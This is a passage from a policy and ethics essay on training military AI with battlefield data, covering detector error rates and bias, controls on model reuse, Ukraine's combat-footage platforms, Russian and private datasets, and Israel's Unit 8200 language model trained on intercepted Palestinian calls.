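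How much a model's performance drops on data unlike its training data varies a great deal. In *BMD-45* (2026), one detector design scored 0.336 on traffic-camera footage when trained on another dataset and 0.838 when trained on local footage. The other dataset had 1.21 million labelled boxes but only about 8,200 different vehicles, and the paper attributes part of the gap to this repetition. Conflict footage has the same weakness because it contains many near-duplicate frames. Performance can also drop sharply within a single war. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested one military vehicle classifier on three public videos from Ukraine and measured accuracies of 81, 45 and 88 percent.

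Published scores often overstate how well a detector will work in the field. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, examined one release of a well-known mountain-rescue dataset and found that 66 of its 103 test images were exact copies of training images. They then set a detector's confidence threshold to allow a fixed number of false alarms per frame at one location. At 15 other locations, the same threshold produced between 1.7 and 3.4 times the target number of false alarms. They also report that an earlier team's detector, which had found 84 percent of people on the same benchmark, produced no useful lead on 18,759 frames from a real search. It missed members of the search party and labelled bushes and rocks as people.

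Researchers have studied the later use of humanitarian models less than one might hope. *SULAND v2* (2026), which presents a dataset for detecting surface landmines, notes that few studies test mine detectors under changed terrain or light, although a missed mine can kill the people the detector is meant to protect.

A detector can also become dangerous without getting any worse at its task, simply because the people in front of it have changed. Suppose a model flags 95 percent of the combatants it sees (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else (its false-positive rate). If s is the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and p the share of combatants among the people seen, the share of flags that are right is

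s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

The table applies this invented model to 10,000 people in three settings.

| Setting | Combatants present | Combatants flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line, 30% combatants | 3,000 | 2,850 | 140 | 95% |
| Town behind the front, 1% combatants | 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Same town, false positives tripled | 100 | 95 | 594 | 14% |

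About one flag in twenty is wrong at the front and two in three are wrong in the town, although the model's sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same in both places. The last row adds a rise in false alarms similar to the worst that Venkat and Anjali measured, though they counted alarms per frame instead of per person. For 95 percent of its flags in the town to be correct, the model could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 2,000, a fortieth of its rate at the front. Where there are no combatants, as at an ordinary border crossing, every flag is wrong.

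An operator who learned to trust the model at the front has no reason to notice the change. Before deployment, a buyer should therefore ask for the false-positive rate in the new place, estimate what share of the people there are combatants, and do this calculation. A supplier's claim of "95 percent accuracy" is not enough to do it.

### Bias

The averages in the table also don't show who gets wrongly flagged. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) defines bias in military AI as an unintended inclination towards or against certain people that is systemic and unfair. An earlier paper from the institute, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), traces this bias to society, development and use. Society shapes which people and buildings appear in the data,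 so a model may learn what protected buildings look like from Western churches and fail to recognise others. Developers add their own assumptions when they choose labels. Bias also arises when a system is used in conditions its designers didn't expect.

According to SIPRI, bias can cause a system to mistake civilians for targets or fail to detect them at all. The first can happen if the system treats prepaid phones as a sign of membership in an armed group in a region where migrant workers rely on them, or if it classifies hunters, or wedding guests firing in the air, as fighters. The second can happen if the training images include no wheelchair users. A system that counts civilians near a target may then leave them out, and the commander will underestimate the harm. War makes this problem worse, because people with disabilities can rise from about 16 percent of a population to as many as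 30 percent during a conflict, so a dataset from before the war may underrepresent them.

Surrender is particularly hard for a model to recognize. In one scenario that SIPRI put to experts, a munition held fire if it detected arms raised above the head. Several experts objected that people surrender differently in different cultures. Footage of surrender is also rare, so a model has few examples of even the most common gesture and might miss others.

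SIPRI finds that no rule of humanitarian law mentions bias, but that existing duties cover much of it. Leaving groups of civilians out of a dataset could breach the duty of constant care, and selecting data negligently, such as by relying only on Western media, could breach the duty of due diligence. It is unsettled whether the ban on "adverse distinction", the nearest rule to a ban on discrimination, applies to targeting. These conclusions come from a literature review, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed invented cases, so they are good evidence of what could go wrong but don't show how often it does. Finding that out would require armies to publish error rates for different groups, which buyers can at least demand.

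Making training data more representative conflicts with privacy. In *'Constant care' must be taken to address bias in military AI*, an article on the ICRC's blog, Bruun and Bo (2025) warn that it means collecting more information about local people, and so possibly more surveillance of them. Staged footage avoids part of this conflict. SARD, one of the rescue datasets in *AegisBench*, consists of drone video of actors pretending to be lost or injured. An army could pay wheelchair users, and people from the region who know how locals surrender, to be filmed in the same way. Staged scenes will miss some of what happens in a real town, but they don't require filming anyone secretly.

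Bruun and Bo also recommend restricting autonomous weapons to situations where bias can do little harm, such as attacks on clearly identifiable military objects with no civilians nearby. This would limit how the owner may use a model, which data alone can't do.

### Whether better data makes force more precise

The main argument for training on conflict data is that it makes attacks more accurate and so spares civilians. Kot and colleagues give a plausible mechanism, which is that developers can use flight logs from drones whose signals the enemy jammed to build drones that stay under control when jammed. The results from Liezenga and colleagues also support the argument, since their detectors were weak because they lacked military images. The CSIS study of Ukraine estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that succeed against their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80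 percent.

This evidence concerns whether a weapon hits the target its operator chose, not whether the operator chose the right one. A more accurate drone also kills wrongly chosen people more reliably. To support its claim that more data lengthens target lists, Privacy International cites +972 Magazine's 2024 report on Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly scored residents of Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender marked up to 37,000 people and was wrong about roughly one in ten in a sample check, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. One source added that the training data had counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, so some errors came from the labels. The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants and described its tools as databases for analysts.

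The officers' accounts suggest that the threshold mattered more than the amount of data. The number of names depended on the score at which the army called someone a militant, so commanders who wanted more targets could lower that score.

Both sides can be right because total harm depends on both the error rate and the number of attacks. Suppose an army makes 100 attacks a month and 10 of them hit the wrong person. Better training data then halves the error rate to 5 percent. The army would hit five wrong people a month if it still made 100 attacks, but 15 if it found three times as many targets and attacked them all.

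Something similar happened in the rescue study by Venkat and Anjali, where no one wanted to find more targets than there were. When a second, larger model rechecked the 16 most promising detections in each frame, the share of people found rose by nearly nine percentage points, but the researchers couldn't show that false alarms fell.

A ministry that justifies training a model by claiming it will make attacks more precise should commit to testing that claim. It should record, before and after deployment, how many attacks it makes, how many hit civilians and what threshold it uses. A gain in precision is easy to believe in some cases, as when a guided drone replaces an artillery barrage on the same truck, but much harder to believe for a system designed to produce lists of people.

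### From the battlefield to police and borders, and back

Privacy International also argues that military technology tends to move quickly into policing and civilian life. In 2005, the US border agency began flying Predator drones, a type the air force had used in Afghanistan and Iraq. The homeland security department's inspector general found in 2014 that the agency still couldn't prove the programme was effective, yet the flights went on. Police in Baltimore first used a camera plane in 2016, without telling the public. It recorded people's movements across much of the city. The founder of the company behind it had developed the technique for the US military to trace people who planted roadside bombs in Iraq.

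Baltimore is also evidence that migration can be stopped. The city held a public trial in 2020 and ended it, and in 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that the programme violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. "Rapidly" is doubtful, because about a decade passed between the use in Iraq and the use in Baltimore. Much of the movement is also from domestic to military use. Clearview had police customers before it offered its face recognition to Ukraine. Anduril, a US defence company, sold camera towers that detect people to the border agency before the Marine Corps bought them to guard bases.

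None of these cases involved a model trained on conflict data, so they don't show how often such models would be reused, but they suggest that reuse is more likely when police can use the technology with hardly any change. That is true of aircraft, face recognition, person detection and voice recognition in a local language. Police have almost no use for a model that tells one type of tank from another. The decision-maker should ask which kind of model the dataset would produce.

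Moving a model from the battlefield to a border crossing also changes what an error means. Soldiers may lawfully attack enemy combatants on sight, but border guards may almost never attack anyone on sight, so a label such as "combatant" has no proper use at a crossing.

### Controls on reuse

Licence terms are the simplest control to impose and the easiest to evade. YOLO11's open-source licence requires people who distribute a modified version to publish its source code but allows any use, including in weapons. Joseph Redmon, who led the original YOLO work, said in 2020 that he had stopped doing computer vision research because of its military uses and its threat to privacy, but this did not affect the copies already in circulation.

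A licence that bans military use offers little protection once a model's weights are public. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Meta's Llama into a military chatbot, although Llama's terms prohibited this. Meta called the use unauthorised but couldn't take the model back. Companies also loosen their own restrictions. The same month, Meta announced that it would permit national security uses of its AI, and in 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance.

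End-use clauses limit a named customer to a stated purpose and usually forbid transfer without permission. They are standard in the arms trade, where some governments also send officials to check compliance. For models, how well they work depends on what the supplier can withhold. A drone detector goes out of date without frequent retraining, so a supplier who discovers a breach can respond by stopping the updates. Ukraine has this leverage over companies that train on its platform without receiving the footage. A supplier has much less leverage over a face recogniser, which needs less retraining because faces don't change to avoid recognition.

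Export control carries criminal penalties but is poorly suited to small models. In January 2025 the US government adopted a rule controlling the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but in May it announced that it would withdraw the rule. The rule's threshold was based on the amount of computation used in training, and a drone detector needs a tiny fraction of that amount. The EU's dual-use regulation requires a licence for some unlisted goods, but mainly if the exporter knows, or an authority warns, that they are meant for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The regulation's list also excludes software in the public domain, so publishing a model can remove a control that would apply if it were sold. Governments could close the gap by controlling models according to their training data, so that any model trained on an army's non-public combat footage would need a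 licence, whatever its size.

Audits can detect problems that contracts prohibit. An auditor can compare the training log with the permitted datasets, test the model at the customer's location, and check the threshold in use. Some of the tools are inexpensive. Vinaykumar and Kamasani's test suite is publicly available and runs on a single ordinary graphics card. Alblas and colleagues tried to automate the slow work of looking for patterns in a classifier's mistakes. Their software grouped the pictures and used a second model to describe what each group had in common. For military vehicles the descriptions overlapped, and the team concluded that the method can't yet replace a human inspector. Access is a larger difficulty, because an army in combat is unlikely to admit auditors from abroad.

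Withholding a model's weights is the only control that doesn't depend on the next user's honesty. It works best for models that run on the owner's servers, such as a food forecast or a speech recogniser for investigators. It isn't possible for a drone that must carry its weights into enemy territory. If losing a copy would be unacceptable, as with a model that recognises the members of one village, the developer should not build a version that runs on a drone.

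### Battlefield data as a club good

Kot and colleagues propose that defence ministries should run all of these controls, and base the proposal on the economics of the data. Economists call something a club good if many people can use it at once and its owner can keep others out, like a subscription television channel. Battlefield data doesn't wear out with use, and in principle anyone on the battlefield can record some of it. Only security rules make it exclusive, so Kot and colleagues call it an artificial club good. They argue that companies often control access to it at present. Britain's defence ministry has admitted that suppliers hold a large amount of its data and that it struggles to get access.

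They reviewed the published policies of NATO, its members and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Only Germany, Britain and the United States had policies that gave them some control over battlefield data, and only the American ones aimed to use it for developing AI. Disputes over contractors' intellectual property hold back even those. Kot and colleagues want ministries to take charge as "club manager" and recommend that they:

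- define who gets access and on what conditions, for example government agencies, allies and vetted contractors
- protect live tactical data differently from older data used for planning and training
- set standards for storing, cataloguing, auditing and deleting data
- track access and punish misuse
- support a body that checks compliance with ethical principles and human rights
- settle disputes over access and intellectual property by transparent arbitration

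The technical recommendations include keeping data out of a single central store. Each branch would hold and answer for its own data under common rules, which limits what a single break-in can expose. Contractors would also have to test their AI on the shared data before a ministry adopts it. This requirement may be the most useful for civilians, because a ministry could include examples of surrendering soldiers, wheelchair users and women with bicycles in the test, and a company whose AI did badly would lose the contract. A ministry also answers to a parliament and courts, unlike a start-up that owns its customers' footage.

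The proposal is much weaker in how it treats the people in the data. The suggested members all want better weapons, and nobody represents the civilians whom the drones film. The oversight body could represent them, but the ministry would choose and support it. Kot and colleagues argue that an army committed to robust AI is therefore committed to using battlefield data for it, and that a shared pool "will lift all boats". Both arguments leave out the people against whom a robust weapon is used. Each new member is also another developer who can build a model, and the recommendations call for tracking who has had access to the data, but not the models those developers take with them.

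A ministry could fix some of this without giving up the club. It could register every model trained on the pool, with its permitted uses and places, and bind later owners to those limits. It could give seats to an ombudsman and to organisations from the filmed districts, with the right to block a dataset or an export. People in the country where an ally next sells the drone would still have no seat. Including them would require the exporting state to accept complaints from foreigners about a weapon it no longer owns, which would be a large concession for a defence ministry.

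## Drone footage

Ukraine's defence ministry already runs a system close to the club that Kot and colleagues recommend. It decides which companies may train on its combat footage, keeps the footage on its own servers, and trades access for technology and allied support. If the crew that filmed the village road were Ukrainian, its clip could well end up in this system.

### The datasets in late 2026

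Ukraine has two AI training platforms, which press reports sometimes confuse. One of them, the Brave1 Dataroom, opened in January 2026. Brave1 is a government programme that funds weapons developers, and its Dataroom is a protected environment that runs on software from the US data company Palantir. *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* describes a first collection of ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, such as the Shahed drones Russia uses to attack Ukrainian cities. Companies that pass a security check use the images to train and test software that finds and intercepts such drones. By June, more than 100 Ukrainian companies were training models there, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

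Avengers Labs also covers the ground war. On 12 March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, announced that allies could train AI models on Ukraine's battlefield data. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) quotes him on "millions of annotated images" from tens of thousands of combat flights. In August Ukraine's Ministry of Defence opened Avengers Labs to Ukrainian companies. The ministry says the collection has 5 million annotated frames, mostly from DELTA, the system Ukrainian commanders use to follow the fighting.

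At 30 frames a second, five million frames come to only about 46 hours of continuous video. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports an archive of more than two million hours that grows by five terabytes a day. If the annotated frames came from an archive of that size, about one frame in 43,000 was kept. That selection determines much of what a model learns about the war, but the only criterion the ministry gives in its announcement is that new data must have practical value in combat.

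On 24 August 2026, President Zelenskyy and Prime Minister Burnham signed an AI partnership that promised Britain access to Avengers Labs. A month later, Livingstone reports, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. The ministry particularly wants drones that keep working when communications are poor or satellite navigation fails. Both governments call Britain the first foreign partner, although Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, notes that Ukraine announced a similar deal with Germany in April. Livingstone explains the claim by saying that Ukraine had shared combat data with allies before but had not given another state access to the training system itself.

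The Ukrainian ministry names three safeguards for the British arrangement. It anonymises the data, releases it after a delay, and makes companies work inside a secure perimeter from which they can't download the dataset.

At least one large private collection is outside Ukraine's control. Enabled Intelligence, a US company, announced in June 2026 that it had added more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war to its training data. Zavadska (2026) reports in *Half a Million Hours of Ukraine Drone Footage Added to AI Dataset* that NATO and Ukrainian users can access the collection, and that the company lists target recognition and intelligence gathering among its uses. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, links the footage to drone swarms that find their own targets.

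Russia announced its own platform on 12 October 2026. According to Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), the Russian defence ministry gives drone developers processed video of multirotor and fixed-wing drones in combat, protects it with encryption and controlled access, and has signed up more than 40 organisations. Sputnik is a state outlet repeating a ministry statement, so the number and the security measures are Russian government claims. The platform's existence is easy to believe, though, because Russia already flies AI-enabled drones against Ukraine, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

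### Who appears in the footage

A large share of the people in the footage are probably enemy soldiers under attack. Many of the drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target through the onboard camera, so the recording ends at the moment of impact. The ministry's published list of what the Avengers data covers consists of tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets. Soldiers filmed in their last seconds presumably fall under "infantry". It is unclear from the list whether annotators distinguish a man who is running from one who is lying wounded, or whether they remove the frames in which a soldier dies. Developers have a reason to keep those frames, since training a drone to steer itself over the last stretch requires close-up pictures of targets.

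Some soldiers try to surrender to drones. Ukraine's army has published instructions for Russian soldiers on how to do this since 2022, and videos of men following a drone towards Ukrainian lines have circulated widely. *The Guardian* reported in 2025 that Ukraine's scoring scheme awarded crews more points for capturing a soldier with a drone's help than for killing one, which gives them a reason to upload such clips. The ministry therefore very probably holds footage that could be used to train a model to recognise surrender.

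The published list of targets has no label for surrendering or wounded soldiers, but this is weak evidence that the dataset lacks one, because a soldier who has surrendered isn't a target. The gap in the published results is more worrying. The ministry reports that its system finds 70 percent of enemy targets, but a system can do that and still mark every surrendering soldier for attack.

Drone footage of places where people still live includes civilians, but Ukraine's dataset probably contains too few of them. The scoring scheme rewards hits, so a crew that breaks off an attack because a woman has cycled into view has no hit to submit, and the ministry gives priority to footage with direct operational relevance. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* describes the dataset as a curated collection of Russian military targets. A model learns when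 not to attack largely from the frames that such curation tends to drop. The ministry may well collect those frames separately, as CSIS says its team did with hard cases of tanks, but it hasn't said so.

Some Russian drone footage shows deliberate attacks on civilians. In May 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine found that Russian drone units had deliberately attacked civilians in and around Kherson for months, and that the killings amounted to crimes against humanity. The evidence included the attackers' own videos, which had appeared on Telegram. A Russian archive of FPV strikes could easily contain similar attacks, with the victims labeled as targets.

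Drones also film their own side, so Ukrainian positions, vehicles and wounded soldiers appear in Ukrainian video. The ministry says it anonymises and delays the data to avoid endangering personnel who are still fighting. Both armies use some of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so a detector that treats every one of them as Russian endangers Ukrainian crews. Whether annotators record which side a vehicle or soldier belongs to is not public, perhaps for good reason, since the answer would help Russia fool the detector.

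### Self-defence and soldiers' lives

Ukraine is defending itself against invasion by Russia, a larger country that it can't match in shells, missiles or aircraft. Its officials argue that it must therefore win on technology. "We must outperform Russia in every technological cycle," Fedorov said when he opened the data to allies, in remarks quoted by Lawfare. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs two Ukrainian drone companies, told NPR that AI gives the weaker side an asymmetric advantage and "can make you 10,000 times more effective". Azhnyuk sells these drones, and he was using the number figuratively.

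The CSIS estimate from the previous section supports a more modest version. By its figures, a crew with autonomous navigation needs one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. Each launch can give away a crew's position, and both armies hunt drone crews, so fewer launches should mean fewer dead Ukrainians. If crews launch as often as before, they are just as exposed, and the benefit is that they hit about five times as many targets.

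The self-defence argument is strongest for the Brave1 Dataroom. Interceptors that recognise Shahed drones protect people in the cities below, and it is hard to think of an objection to training them on images of uncrewed aircraft.

Infantry footage is different because it helps Ukrainian soldiers by making them more efficient at killing Russian ones. A country resisting an invasion may do that, but self-defence doesn't loosen the rules on whom its army may attack. Surrendering soldiers and civilians keep their protection however just the war is, and a badly trained detector puts them at risk.

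UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* asks how a country at war should balance survival, autonomy and ethics. For training data, these aims conflict much less than the question implies. A platform with 5 million annotated frames could add a label for people with raised hands, or set aside a few thousand frames of civilians as a test, with very little effort and without slowing operations at the front, so the need to survive does not excuse skipping such measures. Ukraine would face a painful choice only if protecting the people in the footage made its weapons much worse, as strong differential privacy might.

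Ukraine's allies can use the self-defence argument only for work that contributes to Ukraine's defence. Interfax-Ukraine reports that Ukraine's prime minister, Yuliia Svyrydenko, expects the platform to speed up the development of autonomous systems for the front. Burnham described the British deal as a way of saving lives on the battlefield in Ukraine. A detector that a British company trains in Kyiv and supplies to Ukrainian brigades fits that description. If the company sells the same detector to a third country, Ukraine's defence gains at most some income. Russia's ministry can also truthfully claim that its platform will save its soldiers' lives, but those soldiers are in danger because their government invaded. On McMahan's account of liability, Russia therefore has no justification for using footage of the Ukrainians it attacks.

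### The testing-ground criticism

Human Rights Watch argued in its June 2026 briefing that armies are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it, and that "the battlefield has become a testing ground". It also objected to the speed of AI-assisted attacks, citing Asgard, a British digital targeting system meant to let forces strike targets within minutes of finding them, instead of hours or days.

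The objection is legal as well as moral. An army that discovers a system's faults by using it on people lacked the foresight that the rules on attacks require, and withdrawing the system afterwards doesn't make up for that. Human Rights Watch's warning about reusing one war's data for another has a footnote citing the Reuters report on Ukraine's offer to its allies, so the organisation clearly had this programme in mind.

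The briefing covers systems that help people choose targets. It leaves out weapons that select and attack targets on their own, for which Human Rights Watch wants a separate treaty. Some of the drones that companies develop on Avengers Labs are weapons of this kind. The reasoning about foresight still applies to them, if anything more strongly, because no operator can catch an error before the drone attacks someone.

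One reply is that a large archive of recorded combat lets developers test systems without shooting at anyone. A company can run its detector on clips it has never used in training and find out whether it mistakes stretcher-bearers for riflemen before a drone carrying it takes off. The Dataroom offers testing and validation as well as training for this reason. An ally without access would learn the same lessons in its next war, after people had been harmed. This is a good argument for testing on recorded clips, but clips can't show how people behave when a new kind of drone approaches them, or how far a tired operator trusts the box the detector draws on the screen. Human Rights Watch is right that such tests give only a partial picture.

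The criticism that Ukraine is a testing ground applies much better to another part of its defence industry. Euromaidan Press describes a scheme called Test in Ukraine, which is designed to try out weapons in combat. Ukrainians can answer that every army at war learns with the equipment it has, and that their soldiers would rather have a half-tested drone than none. Soldiers can accept the risk of a drone failing for themselves, but not for the civilians it might hit.

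A decision-maker should therefore treat access to footage and combat trials as separate requests, even when the same company makes both. Training on recorded footage can reduce the number of errors a weapon makes on its first day in use. But a company that trains on the footage and then skips proper testing because it can try the weapon at the front is engaging in the practice Human Rights Watch condemns. A ministry can prevent this by requiring the weapon to reach a published pass mark on recorded clips, including clips of civilians and surrender, before any trial in combat.

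### A market in battlefield data

The other main criticism concerns money and control. MIT Technology Review Japan's *戦場映像がAI訓練に、ウクライナ戦争が生んだ「新たな金脈」* (2026) is the Japanese edition of an article by Cory Alpert, whose English headline refers to a "Wild West marketplace". Alpert accepts that armies have done something like this before, as data from US drones over Syria and Yemen helped to develop the semi-autonomous weapons of the late 2010s, but more organisations can now get access. Companies want the footage because war produces strange situations that they can't stage, and a country under attack gets money and partners in return. Alpert objects that nobody can trace the data, the people in it never consented, the economic relationship is extractive, and no authority regulates the trade.

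Alpert counts more than 100 companies with access, plus the British government, and connects them to a January announcement about data from tens of thousands of drone flights. But the January announcement launched the Dataroom, whose initial collection showed aerial targets, and Fedorov announced the flight data in March. The ministry's own count of 100 companies also refers to the Dataroom, so the number of companies that train on footage of people may be much smaller than Alpert suggests.

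Ukraine does trade access to its combat footage, although much of the payment seems to be in kind. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, reports that the data stays inside Ukraine's protected system, and the article's web address describes the deal as "trading access" for British AI technology. Reuters reports that Ukraine wants to keep its allies' interest and funding in the fifth year of the war.

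Ukrainians can't easily tell whether the deal is a good one. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026) points out that the government's releases on the Dataroom omit who owns the datasets, what Palantir may keep or reuse, and what the partnership costs. Palantir wrote in 2020 that it does not and cannot reuse its clients' data for its own purposes, but that is a general policy, not a term of this contract. Valerii Markus, a Ukrainian serviceman and former chief sergeant, publicly asked what the country receives in exchange for the data and warned that others could turn it into money and influence. His complaint deserves more weight than most because soldiers took risks to gather the footage.

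Ukraine has some regulation in this area. Cabinet resolution No. 310, adopted in March 2026, sets the terms of Avengers Labs, and the ministry has published some of the entry conditions. A company's owners and managers must have no ties to Russia, and the company must own no business there, be free of sanctions, and not operate in occupied territory. These conditions all protect Ukraine from Russia, but none protects the people in the footage or people in the countries where the resulting weapons may be sold.

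The criticism applies best to Enabled Intelligence's dataset. *From Drones to Data*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, argues that the private military business now depends more on controlling capabilities and data than on supplying guards. Enabled Intelligence, which owns half a million hours of combat footage, is a good example. If its customers receive copies, as dataset customers usually do, the company and Ukraine can do little about later uses except sue over a contract.

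Alpert also expected other countries to follow Ukraine's example, and Russia announced its platform less than six weeks after the English article appeared. He argues that a country fighting for its existence shouldn't have to regulate this industry alone, and that the other states and companies involved must help. He doesn't ask Ukraine to stop. That is fair, and some of the help needs no treaty. Britain chooses which dozen companies take part, so it can refuse a company that won't accept limits on what it builds.

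### How the programme does on the six tests

The project partly meets the requirements of applicable law. Resolution No. 310 gives Ukraine a published basis for deciding who may train, which most armies lack. Human rights law also requires a clear rule on reusing images of identifiable people, and the ministry's summary of the resolution doesn't mention one. Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention limits who may see footage that shows a soldier in Ukrainian captivity. Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, so it must review the legality of any weapon it adopts from the project. The Protocol doesn't bind American buyers of Enabled Intelligence's data, but US military policy requires its own legal review of weapons. Russia is a party to the Protocol but left the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022, so Ukrainians its drones have filmed since then can't complain to the European Court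 of Human Rights.

**Use at the front meets the purpose requirement, but one British project does not.** Ukrainian crews didn't start filming to train models. According to Gizmodo's *Ukraine is using millions of hours of drone footage to train AI*, OCHI's developers wanted to show commanders the feeds of nearby crews on one screen, and only later realised that they had training material. A detector that finds Russian vehicles for the same army does much the same job as the commanders did with the screen, so the new purpose is close to the old one.

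The British pilot projects go much further. The UK government's 24 August release, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, announced that the first technology would "protect bases from protestors and hostile actors" at a British defence site, and might later guard airports, prisons and railways. Protesters in Britain are not the enemy in any war, and no Ukrainian soldier recorded anything in order to detect them. The damage may be small here, because the system detects vibration through buried fibre-optic cables and has no obvious use for video of people. The release doesn't specify which Ukrainian data the system uses. But this was the first project the government chose to advertise, which suggests that it was not applying a purpose test.

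Russian soldiers and civilians filmed by the drones can't consent, for the reasons given in the section on consent. To justify the training without consent, the ministry would have to show that a model needs these particular frames, that it has removed faces and places, and that people like those filmed stand to benefit. Pictures of Shahed drones don't need this justification. Training a vehicle detector could be justified if the ministry crops out or blurs passers-by. Outsiders can't judge whether training an infantry detector is justified, because the benefit to surrendering soldiers and civilians depends on labels and tests that the ministry has not described.

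Ukraine's own pilots are the exception, because the ministry could ask them for consent. According to the Japanese edition of Alpert's article, a flight records the operator's control inputs along with the pictures, so the data captures how individual pilots fly. An army can order its pilots to share this data for the war effort, but it should ask them before a foreign company uses their inputs in a commercial product.

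**Ukraine's own recordings meet the condition on how the data was obtained.** The army filmed most of the Avengers footage with its own drones and passed it through its own system, so it should be able to trace each batch. Enabled Intelligence's collection can't be judged without batch records. A buyer should ask which units recorded the video, who authorised them to hand it over, and whether any of it came from social media channels that celebrate killings. Russia's archive fails the condition for any batch that contains footage of the attacks on civilians around Kherson. An army that captures a Russian drone should assume that the drone's model may have been trained on such footage.

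The platform's technical safeguards protect the footage against theft, but they haven't been shown to protect the people filmed. Fedorov, Svyrydenko and Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, all say that companies train on data they can't take away. Ritters writes that partners get "direct access" to the footage, which is probably loose wording. UNITED24 Media reports that the platform follows US government security guidelines and that major firms audit it every year. Those audits check whether an intruder could get in, but not whether annotators mislabel people or what data is retained in the trained models, which companies do take away.

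The public descriptions don't make clear whether "anonymised" means that the ministry has removed only coordinates and unit names, or that it has also blurred faces and cut out recognisable houses. The ministry also hasn't disclosed the length of the delay, which can't be very long for all the data if the platform is to provide the constantly updated datasets that Fedorov promised. A delay of any length does little to protect a Russian conscript filmed surrendering.

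**On the public record, the requirement on later use is not met.** The published entry conditions concern who a company is and don't restrict where it may sell its models or what it may use them for. The first Ukrainian companies have signed licences that may contain such limits, but the ministry hasn't published them. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a defence source as saying that Britain is considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions". British forces would presumably use the resulting detectors outside eastern Ukraine. Detectors tend to do worse in a new location, and a higher share of their alarms may be false. In the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, the two leaders aim for "safe, responsible, and operationally decisive" uses of defence AI, but a company could agree to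 that wording without changing what it does.

Ukraine is in a strong position to demand more from the companies because they depend on it for new footage. It could write permitted uses and countries into each licence, require its consent before any resale, and stop supplying new footage to companies that break the terms. It could also test every finished model on clips the companies haven't seen, showing civilians, medics and surrendering soldiers, and release only the models that pass.

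A British official who receives one of the dozen proposals today has enough information to approve an interceptor trained on pictures of Shahed drones. Approving a vehicle detector is reasonable if the company accepts a ban on resale and the ministry confirms that passers-by can't be recognised in the footage. For a model that finds people, the official should first ask Ukraine for the label list and the error rates on people who must not be attacked. If Ukraine won't share them even in confidence, the official should reject the proposal, because Britain would have no way to measure the weapon's most dangerous mistakes.

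## Intercepted communications

The drone over the village road recorded only how the woman with the bicycle looked from above, but a tap on her phone would have recorded what she told her sister about her debts, health and neighbours. When an army records calls in bulk, most of the speakers may be civilians. Developers have a strong reason to use such calls to train models to understand everyday speech, because people seldom publish transcripts of their phone conversations.

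### The model Unit 8200 trained on Palestinian calls

In March 2025, *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation by *The Guardian*, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was training a large language model on millions of intercepted Palestinian conversations. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the project existed. A *Guardian* extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israeli military reservists using expertise gained at Google, Meta and Microsoft* (2025) mentions text messages as well as calls, and The Jerusalem Post adds that the model learned Lebanese dialects too. One of the security sources put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic, only part of which came from surveillance.

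The project began after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, who presented himself as its lead at a 2024 conference in Tel Aviv, said the army first imagined AI agents that would read all Israeli intelligence every five minutes and predict who the next terrorist would be. OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model, and the models available at the time could handle formal Arabic but not spoken dialects. The army therefore set out to collect all the Arabic data the state had ever held. After October 2023, reservists who worked on language models at technology companies joined the unit, bringing expertise it had lacked.

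Calls with no intelligence value were useful for training. One security source gave the example of someone phoning to say they are waiting outside the school. An analyst would ignore the call, but it helps a model learn how people talk. Developers of a truck detector can drop most frames that show passers-by, but this model is trained on bystanders' conversations.

The aim was a tool that could answer officers' questions about particular people. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees on the project during their reserve duty, said an officer could use such a system to find out whether two people had ever met. A language model may memorise fragments of calls from its training, but it can't reliably reproduce that kind of fact, so the system would probably have to search the stored intercepts for each answer. Training on dialect would let an officer who knows no Arabic query the whole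 archive.

An intelligence source told the reporters that AI lets the army track human rights activists and monitor Palestinian construction in the West Bank, as well as prevent shootings. Other sources said the smaller language models already in use had significantly increased the frequency of arrests. One of these models detects words that suggest "troublemaking". Former American and British security officials thought Israel was taking greater risks with AI in intelligence analysis than their own countries were. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, said an analyst with such a tool might detect threats that people miss, but might also draw false connections with very serious consequences.

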